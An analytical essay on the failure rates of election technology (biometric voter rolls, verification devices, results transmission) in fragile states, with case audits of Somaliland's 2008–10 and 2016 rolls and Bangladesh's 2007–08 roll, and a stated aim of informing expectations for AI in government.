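# How often election technology has failed in fragile states, and what that suggests for AI in government

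## What election technology is bought to fix, and three tests of whether it worked

Election technology is the equipment and software that electoral commissions, the public bodies that run elections, use to compile the voter roll, check who is voting, record and count votes, and collect the results. Many countries still do all of this on paper. But since the mid-2000s, many African, Asian and Latin American states have bought fingerprint readers, voting machines and systems for transmitting results, often after an election that much of the public did not believe. *Introducing Biometric Technology in Elections* (Wolf, Alim and colleagues, 2017), a guide from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, reported that 35 per cent of more than 130 electoral commissions were capturing biometric data (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or the face) when they registered voters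 in 2016.

One such purchase went wrong in Uganda's general election of 15 January 2026. The Electoral Commission had spent 268 billion shillings (roughly 75 million US dollars) on two biometric kits for every polling station to enforce "one person, one vote", according to the Ugandan newspaper The Observer (2026). Some of the kits did not start on the morning of the vote. In *Guidance on Verification of Voters at Polling Stations* (2026), the Commission told its officers to begin at once with the ordinary voters' register.

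A failure on one morning in one country is weak evidence about election technology in general, because newspapers cover the kits that fail and seldom the ones that start on time. It is more useful to know what share of all such purchases worked. That share would also be relevant to AI systems for public administration, which governments in some of the same states are starting to buy and which have a much shorter record.

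### From the voter roll to the final result

Voter registration begins months before polling day. Where few people have a birth certificate or an identity card, a clerk can't tell whether someone has already registered in another district. The roll accumulates duplicates, along with dead people nobody removed and children whom a party brought to register. Election commissions buy biometric registration kits to deal with the duplicates. Each kit has a laptop, a camera and a fingerprint pad, and sometimes a card printer. A central computer later compares the fingerprints of everyone on the roll to find people who appear more than once, a process called deduplication.

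Registration kits are expensive, so commissions often move them between centres. According to Wolf and colleagues, Zambia's commission used 2,000 offline kits to cover 7,700 registration centres in 90 days in 2015. An offline kit can find duplicates only among the records it already holds. The commission can check for duplicates nationally only after someone has carried the data to a central office, and by then a voter may have a card for an entry that the commission later deletes.

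Deduplication does not check age, citizenship or residence. A sixteen-year-old who registers only once will pass, and dead voters stay on the roll until somebody reports their deaths. Fingerprinting also does not help people who never had a fair chance to register. A government can skew the roll by opening few registration centres in opposition districts and closing them early. Wally and McDermott (2015), in *Study on EU EOM Voter Registration Assessment Including Use of New Technologies*, reviewed the European Union's election missions and found that bad administration damaged the same countries' rolls in one election after another, whatever the level of technology.

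On polling day, the officer must first check that each person asking for a ballot is the voter on the list. Impersonation and double voting happen at this stage, and so does ballot stuffing, in which an official waits until late in the afternoon, ticks off the names of people who never came and puts ballots in the box for them. Biometric verification requires a matching fingerprint or face before the officer issues a ballot. A cheaper method is to print a photograph beside each name on the list. The biometric devices usually also count the voters they verify, and this count may be more useful than the matching. If a device recorded 312 voters and the box holds 480 ballots, the difference is evidence of a problem, but it only matters if somebody compares the two numbers and the law attaches a consequence to a mismatch. Verification does not stop vote buying or intimidation, because a voter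 who has been paid or threatened still matches his own fingerprint.

Much of the trouble at the voting stage is simple error. Voters who struggle to read mark ballots in ways that officials reject, and printed ballots arrive late or with mistakes. An electronic voting machine takes the choice by button or touchscreen and either records it directly or prints a marked ballot, so a stray pen stroke no longer spoils a vote. The machines do not stop bribery or threats. They also add a risk that paper ballots did not have, because where the machine's memory is the only record, a recount may find no trace of a fault or tampering.

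Poll workers who count ballots by hand at night, after working since dawn, make mistakes, and a partisan officer can use the count to void valid ballots cast for a rival. Optical scanners are faster and apply the same rule to every ballot, but they also count ballots that someone stuffed into the box.

The last step is adding up the votes. Each polling station writes its count on a signed form, the tally sheet, and the sheets travel through district offices to a national centre. Anyone who handles them on the way can alter or mistype a figure. Results transmission bypasses this route by sending the figures, or an image of the sheet, directly to a central system and sometimes to a public website. If an officer types the totals into a phone, outsiders have to trust that they were typed correctly, whereas a published image lets the parties compare the sheet with the copies their own agents took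 away. Neither method corrects a number that was already wrong when the officer wrote it on the sheet.

Much of what makes elections unfair happens outside this sequence. The equipment described above can't stop a court from barring the strongest challenger or the ruling party from campaigning with public money. Wolf and colleagues also warn that where cheating is common, blocking one method may lead to another, and they point to the exceptions that every biometric system has to allow because of how matching works.

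### How a machine matches a fingerprint

A sensor takes an image of the finger. Software locates distinctive points, typically where a ridge ends or forks, and stores their positions and directions as a compact set of numbers called a template. To compare two prints, a program lines up their templates and scores how well the points agree. Two scans of the same finger never agree completely, because skin stretches and the finger lands at a slightly different angle each time, so someone has to choose how high a score counts as a match.

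If that threshold is low, the system will sometimes match prints from two different people, which is called a false accept. If it is high, the system will sometimes fail to match two prints from the same person, which is called a false reject. With the same equipment and fingers, changing the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Better sensors reduce both errors, and so does recording all ten fingers instead of one. Some people's prints cannot be compared at all, because the scanner cannot read their fingers or the image is too poor to make a usable template.

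A matching error has different effects at the polling station and in deduplication. At the polling station, the device makes a one-to-one comparison between the voter's fingerprint and the record of the person the voter claims to be. A false accept gives an impostor a ballot, and a false reject turns away a genuine voter. In deduplication, the computer compares each record with all the others. A false accept there makes two different people look like one person who registered twice, so an honest voter may lose her registration, while a false reject leaves a real duplicate on the roll.

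The scale also differs enormously. A roll of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 50 trillion for ten million voters. If the system wrongly matches only one in a billion pairs of different people, it will still flag about 50,000 pairs by mistake. A higher match threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more real duplicates. Commissions therefore need a great deal of computing power, and people to examine the doubtful pairs. Wolf and colleagues note that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not afford the computing and handed the work to foreign companies.

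False rejects cause most of the visible trouble at the polling station. If the devices fail to recognise 2 per cent of ten million genuine voters, they wrongly reject 200,000 people. People with calloused, injured or dirty fingers are more likely to be rejected, and heat, humidity and dust make scanning less reliable. When Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, came to vote in January 2026, the machine did not recognise his fingerprints and officials resorted to facial recognition (Etyang 2026, *Fingerprints not found! Machine fails Museveni during Uganda polls*).

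Every such system therefore needs a manual fallback, a paper procedure for voters or whole stations where the technology does not work. The officer might check a printed photograph and have the voter sign a form. Much of the system's value depends on how the commission writes this rule. A strict rule disenfranchises people with worn fingerprints, while a lax one lets an impostor get past the machine by failing the scan and asking for the form. Wolf and colleagues recommend recording every exception at registration and investigating areas where exceptions are very common, and the same precaution makes sense on polling day.

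### Which states count as fragile

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little capacity to manage, absorb or mitigate it. The OECD's *Multidimensional Fragility Dashboard* describes how analysts statistically combine 56 indicators across six dimensions (economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal) into one score for each of 177 countries and territories. A score of −1.18 or below means high fragility, and −2.7 or below means extreme. These cut-offs follow natural gaps in the data and can shift a little between editions. The most recent edition, *States of Fragility 2025* (2025), rates 43 places as high and 18 as extreme.

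Below, "fragile state" is shorthand for any of those 61. The OECD (2025) dropped "fragile context" as a general label in this edition, arguing that fragility is a matter of degree and present everywhere. But counting failures requires a cutoff, and this one at least was set by people with no stake in election technology.

Afghanistan, Chad, Iraq and Somalia are in the extreme group. Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Kenya, Malawi, Mali, Mozambique and Pakistan also count as fragile. Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe do too. All five were on the OECD's 2022 list, and the OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) lists only three departures since then. Bolivia, Brazil, Ghana, India and Namibia fall outside the fragile groups, as does the Philippines, which the OECD puts in its medium-to-low group. Elections in these countries serve as a comparison.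 If verification devices broke down as often in Ghana as in Kenya, fragility would be a poor explanation of the breakdowns.

Some cases are borderline. The three countries that left the high group in 2025, Benin, Honduras and Lesotho, had been in it for a decade. Malawi, which has tended to be near the boundary, joined the group. Somaliland runs its own elections but has no rating separate from Somalia's. Applying a 2025 list to an election held in 2007 is also imperfect, but most places stay on the list for years. Of the 56 places the OECD identified when it first used this framework in 2016, 50 are still in the high or extreme group.

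### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which some outcome occurred, and it is a sensible starting point for a forecast. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and choosing it is the hard part of calculating a base rate.

Suppose a fragile state plans to buy verification devices, and that 12 of 40 earlier purchases by various countries failed, a base rate of 30 per cent. Suppose also that ten of the 40 purchases were in fragile states and that six of those ten failed, a rate of 60 per cent. The narrower class is closer to the buyer's situation, but it contains only ten cases. By the usual 95 per cent standard, its results are compatible with an underlying failure rate between about 26 and 88 per cent, compared with about 17 to 47 per cent for all 40 purchases. No formula settles how much precision a forecaster should give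 up for a closer match, but people can argue about whether the feature that defines the narrower class, here fragility, is really related to failure. That is harder to judge when the past cases are fingerprint readers and the future case is an AI system that screens welfare claims.

The list of cases also has to be drawn up from records of who bought what, before anyone checks the outcomes. A list compiled from press reports of broken machines would yield a useless failure rate of near 100 per cent, because it would leave out most of the machines that worked.

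### The technical, delivery and purpose tests

"Failure" of election technology can mean a flat battery or a stolen election, and either can happen without the other, so each system needs three separate tests.

A system passes the technical test if the equipment worked at 90 per cent or more of the sites where the commission deployed it. A fingerprint reader still counts as working at its site if it occasionally rejects a good fingerprint, but not if it rejects most of them.

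A system passes the delivery test if the commission could use it as planned, without postponement, suspension or widespread manual fallback. Even working devices fail this test if they reach the country a month late or a court forbids their use.

A system passes the purpose test if the problem it was bought to fix was smaller afterwards on a named measure. For registration kits, that measure might be the number of duplicates on the roll, and for results transmission, the number of stations where the announced figure differs from the tally sheet. The test does not require proof that the system caused the improvement, so a system still passes if fraud fell because the race was less close. Showing that the technology made the difference takes an experiment or something close to one.

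An invented election shows how a system can pass some tests and fail another. A commission buys fingerprint readers for 10,000 polling stations to stop ballot-stuffing. On election day the readers work at 9,600 stations (96 per cent), the other 400 use the paper procedure, and voting goes ahead on schedule. The system passes the technical and delivery tests, so anyone who assessed only the equipment would call the project a success. The named measure of stuffing is the number of stations reporting turnout above 95 per cent, which is rarely believable. That number has risen from 600 at the previous election to 650, so the system fails the purpose test. Officers in the ruling party's strongholds checked real voters' fingerprints all day, then added ballots to the box and extra votes to the tally sheet after closing. The readers' own counts would have exposed them, but nobody compared those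 counts with the tally sheets.

Readers that work at only 80 per cent of stations fail the technical test, but they may still deter enough cheats to pass the purpose test, because nobody planning a fraud knows in advance which stations will have a broken one.

These thresholds are working conventions for this comparison, and no electoral body or court set them. Using 95 per cent instead of 90 would increase the number of failures counted. The rough case for 90 is that in a national election with 10,000 stations of 500 voters each, the worst-served tenth of stations would have half a million voters, enough to decide a close race.

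If the evidence for a test is missing, the result is coded "unclear" rather than pass or fail. This will happen often, especially for the purpose test. Wally and McDermott explain that observers need a government's consent to see the voter database, and mention that Benin, Togo and Fiji asked analysts to leave. They also found that EU missions to Mali and Côte d'Ivoire left deficient voter rolls out of their final reports, so an observer report without criticism is not good evidence of a pass. Unclear cases make the failure rate less certain. If four systems in ten pass, three fail and three are unclear, the failure rate among the decided cases is 43 per cent, but the true rate for all ten could be between 30 and 60 per cent.

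A loser's rejection of the result counts as failure on any of the tests only when there is evidence others can check, such as a device log, an audit or a court's finding of fact. Losing candidates have strong reasons to blame the machines whether or not the machines worked, and Wally and McDermott observe that contestants tend to attack the voter roll for political gain. Likewise, a loser's concession does not show that the equipment worked.

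## Cross-country counts of adoption and disputes

International surveys of election practice give a rough count of how many states use each kind of equipment. A newer dataset shows how many African presidential elections were disputed in court. Some people take the two together as evidence that the technology has backfired.

### How many states use the equipment

The widest survey is International IDEA's *ICTs in Elections Database* (ICTs are information and communication technologies), which covers about 175 countries and territories. It began as a questionnaire sent to electoral commissions between 2014 and 2016. International IDEA says its staff have since updated it from commission websites, news articles and observer reports, usually around the time of an election. Each entry therefore has its own date, ranging from 2014 to 2025 for registration and electronic voting, and from 2014 to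 2026 for polling stations.

| Continent | Fingerprints at registration | Photographs only at registration | Biometrics at polling stations | Electronic voting in national elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 26 of 51 | 1 of 51 | 19 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Americas | 12 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 8 of 25 |
| Asia | 6 of 42 | 4 of 42 | 13 of 42 | 10 of 43 |
| Europe | 0 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 2 of 43 | 7 of 44 |
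| Oceania | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

About half the states in Africa and the Americas take voters' fingerprints at registration, and no European state does. The question does not apply to 38 of the 44 European states, typically because they draw the electoral roll from a population register they already keep.

The polling-station figures probably overstate how many states check voters by machine, because International IDEA counts a photograph as biometric data. The Central African Republic takes only photographs at registration, and an officer can compare these with voters' faces without a machine, but the country still counts as using biometrics on polling day. International IDEA also lists Eswatini and Malawi as using biometrics at the polls, in entries from 2014. However, *Biometric Elections in Poor Countries*, a Center for Global Development paper (Gelb and Diofasi 2016),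 found only three African countries that had used or attempted biometric identification of voters there by 2016: Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria.

The registration figures probably err in the other direction, understating the use of biometrics. Gelb and Diofasi list Benin among the countries that paid for biometric voter registration in 2011, but the database's 2021 entry for Benin is "not applicable". Gelb and Diofasi also describe how Pakistan used its biometric identity-card system to help rebuild its roll in 2012, removing almost half the old entries, yet the database records only photographs for Pakistan. A state can depend heavily on fingerprints collected by another agency, and a question about what the electoral commission collects won't capture that dependence.

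Electronic voting is rarer and often reaches few voters. According to International IDEA, 34 states use it in some official election and 27 of them in national ones, but only 14 offer it to all voters. New Zealand, the one state in Oceania with electronic voting in national elections, offers it only to voters abroad. The only African case listed is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its entry dates from 2018.

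Many entries are old. Ten of the 51 African entries on registration date from 2014. *Digital Dilemmas* (Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis, 2018) estimated that roughly half of Africa's national elections involved some digital equipment. By 2025 the share was much higher, at least south of the Sahara, where *Smart Tech, Old Tricks* (Acheampong, 2025) found some form of election technology in virtually every country that holds multiparty elections.

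### How many elections ended in court

Acheampong, a researcher at the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), compiled a dataset of 120 presidential elections in 35 sub-Saharan countries between 2006 and 2025. Of these, 82 (68 per cent) led to court cases. Acheampong also examined 80 petitions against presidential results, of which 59 (74 per cent) centred on digital tools, 12 did not raise the technology, and nine raised it only partly or ambiguously.

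These figures count allegations by losing candidates. A petition that blames the fingerprint readers is included in the 59 whether or not the readers failed, and courts upheld the result in most cases. Acheampong discusses two annulments, of Kenya's 2017 election and Malawi's 2019 election. The best-known evidence in Malawi was correction fluid on paper tally sheets. Once almost every roll is biometric and almost every tally passes through a computer, a complaint about either will almost certainly involve a digital tool.

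It is also unclear whether losers contest more elections than they used to. Gelb and Diofasi reproduce data that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg compiled on 256 African elections from 1989 to 2007, mostly before the digital era. Losing parties disputed the results of 174 of them, or 68 per cent, at least for a time. This matches Acheampong's figure only by coincidence, since Lindberg included parliamentary elections and counted any refusal to accept the result, whereas Acheampong counted presidential elections that went to court. Still, disputes were clearly common before election technology was. More of them may now go to court.

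Acheampong gives two reasons why technology would have that effect. The first is that new equipment needs new regulations, which a commission can break. When Ghana introduced biometric verification in 2012, its rules required it before voting. The losing side then asked the Supreme Court to annul millions of votes, partly because devices had failed at many polling stations. The court ruled against them by five votes to four. The second reason is that digital systems leave evidence, such as server logs, biometric records and screenshots of a results website, so a petitioner no longer depends on witnesses and paper forms.

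Both mechanisms could increase the number of lawsuits without making any election worse. If a log lets a candidate prove fraud that would have gone unnoticed on paper, the lawsuit is arguably a sign that the system helped. A lack of lawsuits is equally hard to interpret, because an opposition that expects no help from the courts may not sue.

### Falling trust in electoral commissions

The case that technology made things worse draws on surveys as well as lawsuits. Acheampong uses data from Afrobarometer, a network that interviews nationally representative samples of Africans face to face. Between 1999 and 2025, the share of people who do not trust their electoral commission "at all" more than doubled, while the share who trust it "a lot" fell.

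*As Africans enter busy political year, scepticism marks weakening support for elections* (Akinocho, 2024) compares the same 27 countries across five rounds of the survey. The share of people who trusted the commission "somewhat" or "a lot" was 51 per cent in both 2011/13 and 2014/15, then fell to 46, 45 and finally 41 per cent in 2021/23. In the newest figures, from *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026), 38 per cent of people across 37 countries trusted the commission in 2024/25 and 57 per cent did not. The equivalent average in the previous round, for a slightly different set of countries, was 39 per cent, so the decline may have levelled off.

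Ratings of the elections themselves have fallen too. Acheampong cites the "Democratic Elections" indicator of the Ibrahim Index of African Governance, which shows a steady but modest decline for Africa as a whole from 2014 to 2023. Malephane and colleagues report that across 28 countries, the share of people who called their last national election largely free and fair fell from 64 per cent in 2014/15 to 57 per cent in 2024/25.

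Trust and perceived quality fell while the equipment spread. Acheampong concludes that technology is adding to the doubts it was supposed to remove, and some cases fit. In Zimbabwe in 2018, opposition groups found duplicate and ghost entries on a new biometric roll. In Nigeria in 2023, the public results website slowed down at the critical moment, and many people suspected manipulation. Trust in Nigeria's election commission fell from 23 per cent in the survey before that election to 16 per cent in the one after it.

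### Whether technology caused the decline

The trends are weak evidence about cause, because trust in almost everything fell. Afrobarometer's *Across Africa, public trust in key institutions and leaders is weakening* reports declines since 2011 for all 11 institutions and types of leader that the survey covered. Parliaments lost 19 percentage points, ruling parties 16, presidents 12 and courts 10. The commissions' loss of 10 points in Akinocho's 27 countries is no larger than these, and parliaments lost trust without adopting fingerprint readers.

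The dates also make it difficult to compare conditions before and after adoption. Gelb and Diofasi report that 23 sub-Saharan countries were already using or introducing biometric systems for voters by 2012. The two series on election quality begin in 2014, so for many countries they contain no data from before adoption. The series on trust begins a little earlier, but it was flat in the years when adoption was growing quickly. A delayed effect could explain that, but so could many other events of the past decade.

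Acheampong's data contain too few paper elections for a useful comparison with digital ones. Suppose that ten of the 120 elections were on paper and that five of those ten went to court, compared with 77 of the 110 digital ones. The rates would be 50 and 70 per cent, but five out of ten is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between 19 and 81 per cent, so the comparison would not show whether digital elections are more likely to go to court.

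Surveys offer a somewhat better comparison group, because they include countries whose commissions take no biometrics. I matched the trust figures from Malephane and colleagues with International IDEA's registration entries and found 22 African countries that take fingerprints and seven that record no biometric data: Botswana, Congo-Brazzaville, Madagascar, Mauritius, Seychelles, South Africa and Tunisia. On average, 39 per cent of people trusted the commission in the fingerprinting countries and 37 per cent in the other seven. These averages show no sign that biometric registration goes with lower trust, but with so few countries, and some entries more than ten years old, a moderate effect in either direction could go undetected.

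The fingerprinting countries range from 11 per cent in Comoros to 79 per cent in Tanzania, a spread far larger than the gap between the groups. The figure for Senegal's commission rose from 39 to 69 per cent between the last two rounds. Senegal already took fingerprints at registration and still does not use biometrics at polling stations, so its peaceful transfer of power in 2024 seems a likelier explanation for the rise than any technology the commission bought.

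Tanzania shows why high trust in an election commission is not evidence of clean elections. Interviews there took place in August and September 2024, about a year before an election that, according to Malephane and colleagues, was held with opposition leaders in jail and amid reports of widespread manipulation and violence. Falling trust, in turn, might only mean that voters have become better informed. For the purpose test, trust surveys are useful mainly where the system's stated purpose was to raise trust.

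Another difficulty is that states buy this equipment because their elections are in trouble. Kenya invested heavily in biometrics after violence following its 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people. In Lindberg's data, losers disputed 85 of the 87 elections in which irregularities had affected the result, but only one of the 12 that were entirely free and fair. If countries with bad elections are the most likely to buy the equipment, buyers will have more disputes than non-buyers even if it has no effect.

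Because countries tend to buy the technology after a disastrous election, comparing one country before and after its purchase is also misleading, this time in the technology's favour. An unusually bad election is likely to be followed by a less bad one whatever the election commission does. Kenya's 2013 election was much less violent than its 2007 election, but the fingerprint kits should not be credited with the whole difference.

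A regression across countries can adjust for some of this. In *The Determinants of Electoral Registration Quality*, James and Garnett used data on registration procedures in 159 countries to study what predicts a good voter roll. They separate accuracy (few false, outdated or duplicate entries) from completeness (few eligible people missing). Rolls were more complete, and also somewhat more accurate, where the state registers citizens automatically. They were also better on both measures where the electoral commission performed better. The study mainly compares automatic registration with registration by the individual, so it gives no estimate for fingerprint kits. But a simple comparison of biometric and non-biometric countries leaves out both automatic registration and the commission's performance. A poorly run commission may have both a bad roll and new kits, and such a comparison would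 then attribute the effects of poor management to the kits.

A stronger design would be a panel that follows the same countries through several elections and compares recent adopters of a system with countries that have not adopted it yet. Much of the data already exists. Akinocho's series covers 27 countries and five survey rounds, and Acheampong's dataset has 120 elections. Since 2018 International IDEA has also kept old entries when it adds new ones, so adoption dates are becoming easier to recover. But many countries adopted within a few years of each other, and some introduced several systems at once. Kenya used biometric registration, electronic voter identification and electronic results transmission in the same 2013 election, so it would be hard to tell which of them mattered even with a good panel.

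### Using the counts as a denominator

The counts are more useful than the trends for estimating a failure rate. For each type of equipment, the database gives a list of states to check, and it was compiled without regard to which machines broke. But its entries record whether a state used the equipment, not whether it worked. Uganda has a "yes" for biometrics at polling stations in 2021, and would have one even if every reader had failed.

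Counting only current users would also make the technology look better than it was, because states that abandon a system drop off the list, and some presumably abandon it because it failed. Acheampong names Namibia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as African pioneers of voting machines, but International IDEA's 2025 entry for Namibia records no electronic voting. The denominator therefore has to include past as well as present deployments.

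The failure rate also depends on whether an analyst counts purchases or deployments. If a commission buys one set of readers and uses them in three elections, and they fail in the first but work in the next two, the failure rate by deployment is one in three. The rate by purchase depends on which election the analyst looks at. Acheampong's 120 elections are a starting list of deployments in sub-Saharan Africa, but the 59 petitions are not a count of the failures among them. That count has to come from evidence about the equipment, beginning with audits of the voter rolls.

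## Audits of biometric voter rolls

Auditors of a voter roll check whether the people on it exist and are entitled to vote, and whether any eligible voters are missing. Deduplication covers only part of the first task. Auditors need other records and door-to-door surveys for the rest.

### How auditors test a roll

The easiest checks use only the database. An analyst counts the records, looks for repeated names and birth dates, and makes sure every voter is assigned to a real polling station. Wally and McDermott cite an assessment of Bangladesh's roll which found that one database expert can usually finish such tests in a few days. Matching on text alone is unreliable in a large country, where many people share a name and a birth date, and where clerks often enter 1 January for anyone who doesn't know their birthday. An unusually large number of very old voters suggests nobody has been removing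 the dead, but the analyst can't tell which voters have died without a trustworthy list of deaths.

Auditors can also compare the roll with the census. If a district has 100,000 adults and 115,000 registered voters, at least 15,000 entries should not be there, assuming the census is right. A total that matches the census is less informative, because a roll of 100,000 could contain 10,000 duplicates and leave out 10,000 adults.

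Auditors have to visit a sample of the people on a roll to find out whether they are really there. In a list-to-voter survey, they take every *n*th name from the roll and send someone to the address. For a sample of 1,000 from a roll of eight million, they take every 8,000th name. If the surveyors cannot trace 50 of the 1,000, about 5 per cent of the roll is suspect, or 400,000 entries. With the usual margin of error, the range is roughly 4 to 6.5 per cent. The margin is wider if the surveyors save on travel by visiting many people in a few villages.

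In a voter-to-list survey, surveyors approach people at random, ask whether they have registered, and check the roll for those who say they have. Anyone missing may be a voter whom the commission wrongly removed. Wally and McDermott point out that this survey does not measure how many people never registered. Sampling is also harder than in a list-to-voter survey, because few countries have a complete list of residents to draw from.

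The European Union's audit of Senegal's roll in 2010 used both surveys and added a third check, in which surveyors took local lists to traditional leaders and asked who had died or moved away. Twenty census-takers did the fieldwork in ten days. Even so, the EU had completed only three full audits by 2015. Wally and McDermott advise against auditing close to an election because a losing candidate could use the findings to seek an annulment. For most elections, then, the public has no sample audit and has to rely on the commission's own figures.

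### Why removing many duplicates does not prove that a roll is clean

Commissions like to publish the number of duplicates they removed. If a roll has *D* surplus entries and the matching system finds a share *q* of them, the commission removes *qD* and leaves (1 − *q*)*D* behind. It publishes only *qD*, which can be large because the system is good or because the roll contained a lot of fraud.

Two commissions, each with a roll of ten million entries, could announce that they had removed almost the same number of duplicates, yet leave very different numbers behind. If the first roll has 300,000 duplicates and the system finds 95 per cent of them, the commission removes 285,000 and leaves 15,000. If the second has 1.3 million duplicates and the system finds 22 per cent, the commission removes 286,000 and leaves more than a million.

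A detection rate of 22 per cent is plausible. The system can detect a duplicate only if both records contain a usable fingerprint. If only 47 per cent of records have one, and the gaps are random, the chance that both do is 0.47 × 0.47, or about 22 per cent. The true rate would probably be lower, because people who register twice have a reason to avoid the scanner. An auditor can estimate the detection rate, *q*, by adding, say, 1,000 known duplicates to a copy of the database and counting how many the system finds.

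The published figure may also include entries that were never duplicates. Some are false matches between two real people. Others dropped off the list for unrelated reasons, as happened in Somaliland, where 47 per cent of records actually had a fingerprint.

### Somaliland's fingerprint roll, 2008–10

Somaliland held three elections without a voter roll before a 2007 law required one. Its electoral commission, president and parties chose to register voters by fingerprint. Interpeace, the peacebuilding organisation that gave the commission technical help, said it and the donors had explicitly advised a simpler manual system. The donors still paid more than US$10 million.

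International Crisis Group's *Somaliland* (2009) reports that the supplier had two months to build a custom biometric registration system, and operators had five days to register each region. Scanners were slow and printers clogged, but the main problem was organised cheating by clans, which wanted to appear as numerous as possible, and by people who wanted the free identity card that came with registration. Operators let people skip the fingerprint or use a different finger each time they registered. Party agents and officials who should have objected joined in or gave way to pressure. The commission might have deterred some of this by running the matching software after the first region, but the government blocked that as unfair to that region.

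Of about 1.3 million records, 53 per cent had no fingerprint. The share rose as registration moved from region to region:

| Region, in order of registration | Records without a fingerprint | Records the computer disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Saxil | 24% | 8% |
| Awdal | 41% | 10% |
| Hargeysa | 46% | 8% |
| Togdheer | 59% | 16% |
| Sanaag | 68% | 29% |
| Sool | 72% | 22% |

Technicians then added facial recognition, but nobody had planned for it when operators took the photographs, and many were too poor to match. Daud's *Civil Registration Breakthrough for Somaliland* summarises a July 2009 evaluation by the American firm Creative Associates, which found that the matching software worked but caught fewer duplicates than expected, and that more than 150 registrations combined one fingerprint with different faces. The software cut the list to 1.14 million. Creative Associates thought the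 list good enough to use if the commission took other precautions against double voting, but four of the seven commissioners voted to discard it. The opposition announced a boycott, and three young men died when police confronted crowds outside parliament in September 2009.

A new commission cleaned up the roll in 2010 by reviewing records by hand and issuing new voter cards. According to Somaliland Press' *NEC office announces final voters list* (2010), the commission said it had removed 305,746 of the original 1,375,660 names because of duplication, under-age registration and other irregularities. *Vote for Peace II* (2023), a detailed account of that election, reports that the clean-up left about 1.15 million names, and that the final roll of 1,069,914 included only people whose cards had been collected. So about 80,000 of the 305,746 names were left out because nobody had collected their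 cards.

Many duplicates also survived. A 2010 expert report to the commission, quoted in Biometric Update's *Somaliland election commission testing iris biometric-based voter registration system*, put them at "possibly around 30%" of the register. Removing 30 per cent of the final list leaves about 750,000 people, which fits the estimate of 700,000 to 800,000 eligible voters in Sanders (2009), *Somaliland strives to distinguish itself in troubled region*.

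The roll fails the technical test because most records in the last three regions had no fingerprint. *Vote for Peace II* blames the field teams rather than the equipment. That verdict is not neutral, since the paper draws on researchers from Interpeace's local partner, but the Crisis Group also considered fraud the biggest problem. Either way, equipment that operators can bypass so easily is not doing its job. The roll also fails the delivery test, because the dispute over it helped delay the presidential election from April 2008 to June 2010.

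The purpose test is harder to apply, and "unclear" is the fairest code. Even with perhaps 300,000 duplicates left, the roll may have reduced double voting, but there was no earlier roll to compare it with. In 2010, 538,246 people voted. Somaliland then abandoned the roll for the 2012 local elections, and the count rose to 810,858. DFID's *Somaliland Election Programme* (2013), a review by the British aid ministry, credits civic education for the "impressive turnout", but also notes that polling was open to multiple voting because there was no registry and the ink did not work well. Local contests may also have drawn more people.

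### The iris roll of 2016

After 2012, Somaliland law again required a voter roll. The National Electoral Commission tested iris scanners in 2014, for five days each at one urban and one rural centre. The commission's *Pioneering New Ways to Build Reliable Voter Registers Quickly* gives two reasons for dropping fingerprints. Manual work wears down farmers' and herders' fingerprints, and politicians accepted iris scans more readily than fingerprinting, which they associated with global identity databases. During the first registration, rumours had spread that Western countries would get the fingerprints to use against migrants.

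Registration ran from January to September 2016. Hasan reports in *Though Challenges Remain, Voter Registration Highly Successful* that each region had 28 days instead of five, with many centres in the first week and mobile teams in the last. International observers visited 110 centres and found at least one party agent at 73 per cent of them. Clans still mobilised their members. One parliamentary candidate reportedly helped bring people from across the Ethiopian border, each of whom received a large bag of rice and sugar. The incentive to inflate numbers remained, but registering more than once had become harder.

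The commission registered 873,331 people. Biometric Update's *Somaliland election saw Iris ID technology deployed* reports a company estimate that 30,000 duplicates were found, about 3 per cent. That figure is weak evidence by itself, both for the reasons given above and because the company was selling the product. The total is better evidence. The 2010 roll had at least a third more names than the estimated number of eligible voters, whereas 873,331 is plausible after seven years of population growth. The final list was smaller, with 704,089 names according to Horn Diplomat's *Conclusion of the Voter Registration Process and Election Preparations* (2017). Duplicates explain only a small part of that drop, and uncollected cards probably explain much of the rest, as in 2010.

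The iris roll passes the purpose test when compared with the estimated number of voters, although a list-to-voter survey would have been more convincing. It also passes the technical test, but on weaker evidence. Schueller and Walls called the registration "highly successful" in *Report by International Observers on the 2016 Voter Registration Process in Somaliland*, and the observers concluded that its delays were not technical. However, Hiiraan Online's *Slow internet casts doubt on Somaliland’s voter registration process* (2016) reported hours of queuing and poor connections in Awdal.

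Somaliland's voter roll is a borderline pass on delivery. Registration took over eight months instead of four and a half, and the election moved from March to November 2017. But the main cause of the postponement was a drought that had driven herders far from where they were supposed to register and vote. *Voter Behaviour in Somaliland* (Academy for Peace and Development, 2017) dates the provisional list to December 2016, three months before the original polling day. The roll would fail on delivery if every postponement counted as a failure, whatever its cause.

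### Bangladesh's new roll, 2007–08

Bangladesh replaced its roll under very different conditions. The roll for the January 2007 election had more than 90 million names, perhaps 12 million too many, and the main opposition alliance refused to take part. The president declared a state of emergency, and an army-backed caretaker government cancelled the vote.

The commission then compiled a new roll from scratch, and soldiers provided much of the labour and transport. Enumerators went from house to house to fill in forms, and operators later photographed and fingerprinted people at local centres. The finished roll had about 81 million names, and the commission used it in the vote on 29 December 2008, on the schedule it had announced the year before. IFES, an American organisation that assists electoral commissions, assessed the list before the vote and found it highly accurate. This finding matters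 because a commission can also shrink a roll by leaving out real people.

Bangladesh passes the delivery test and, judged by the number of surplus names, the purpose test. The technical result is unclear because a good final list does not show how many centres had working kits.

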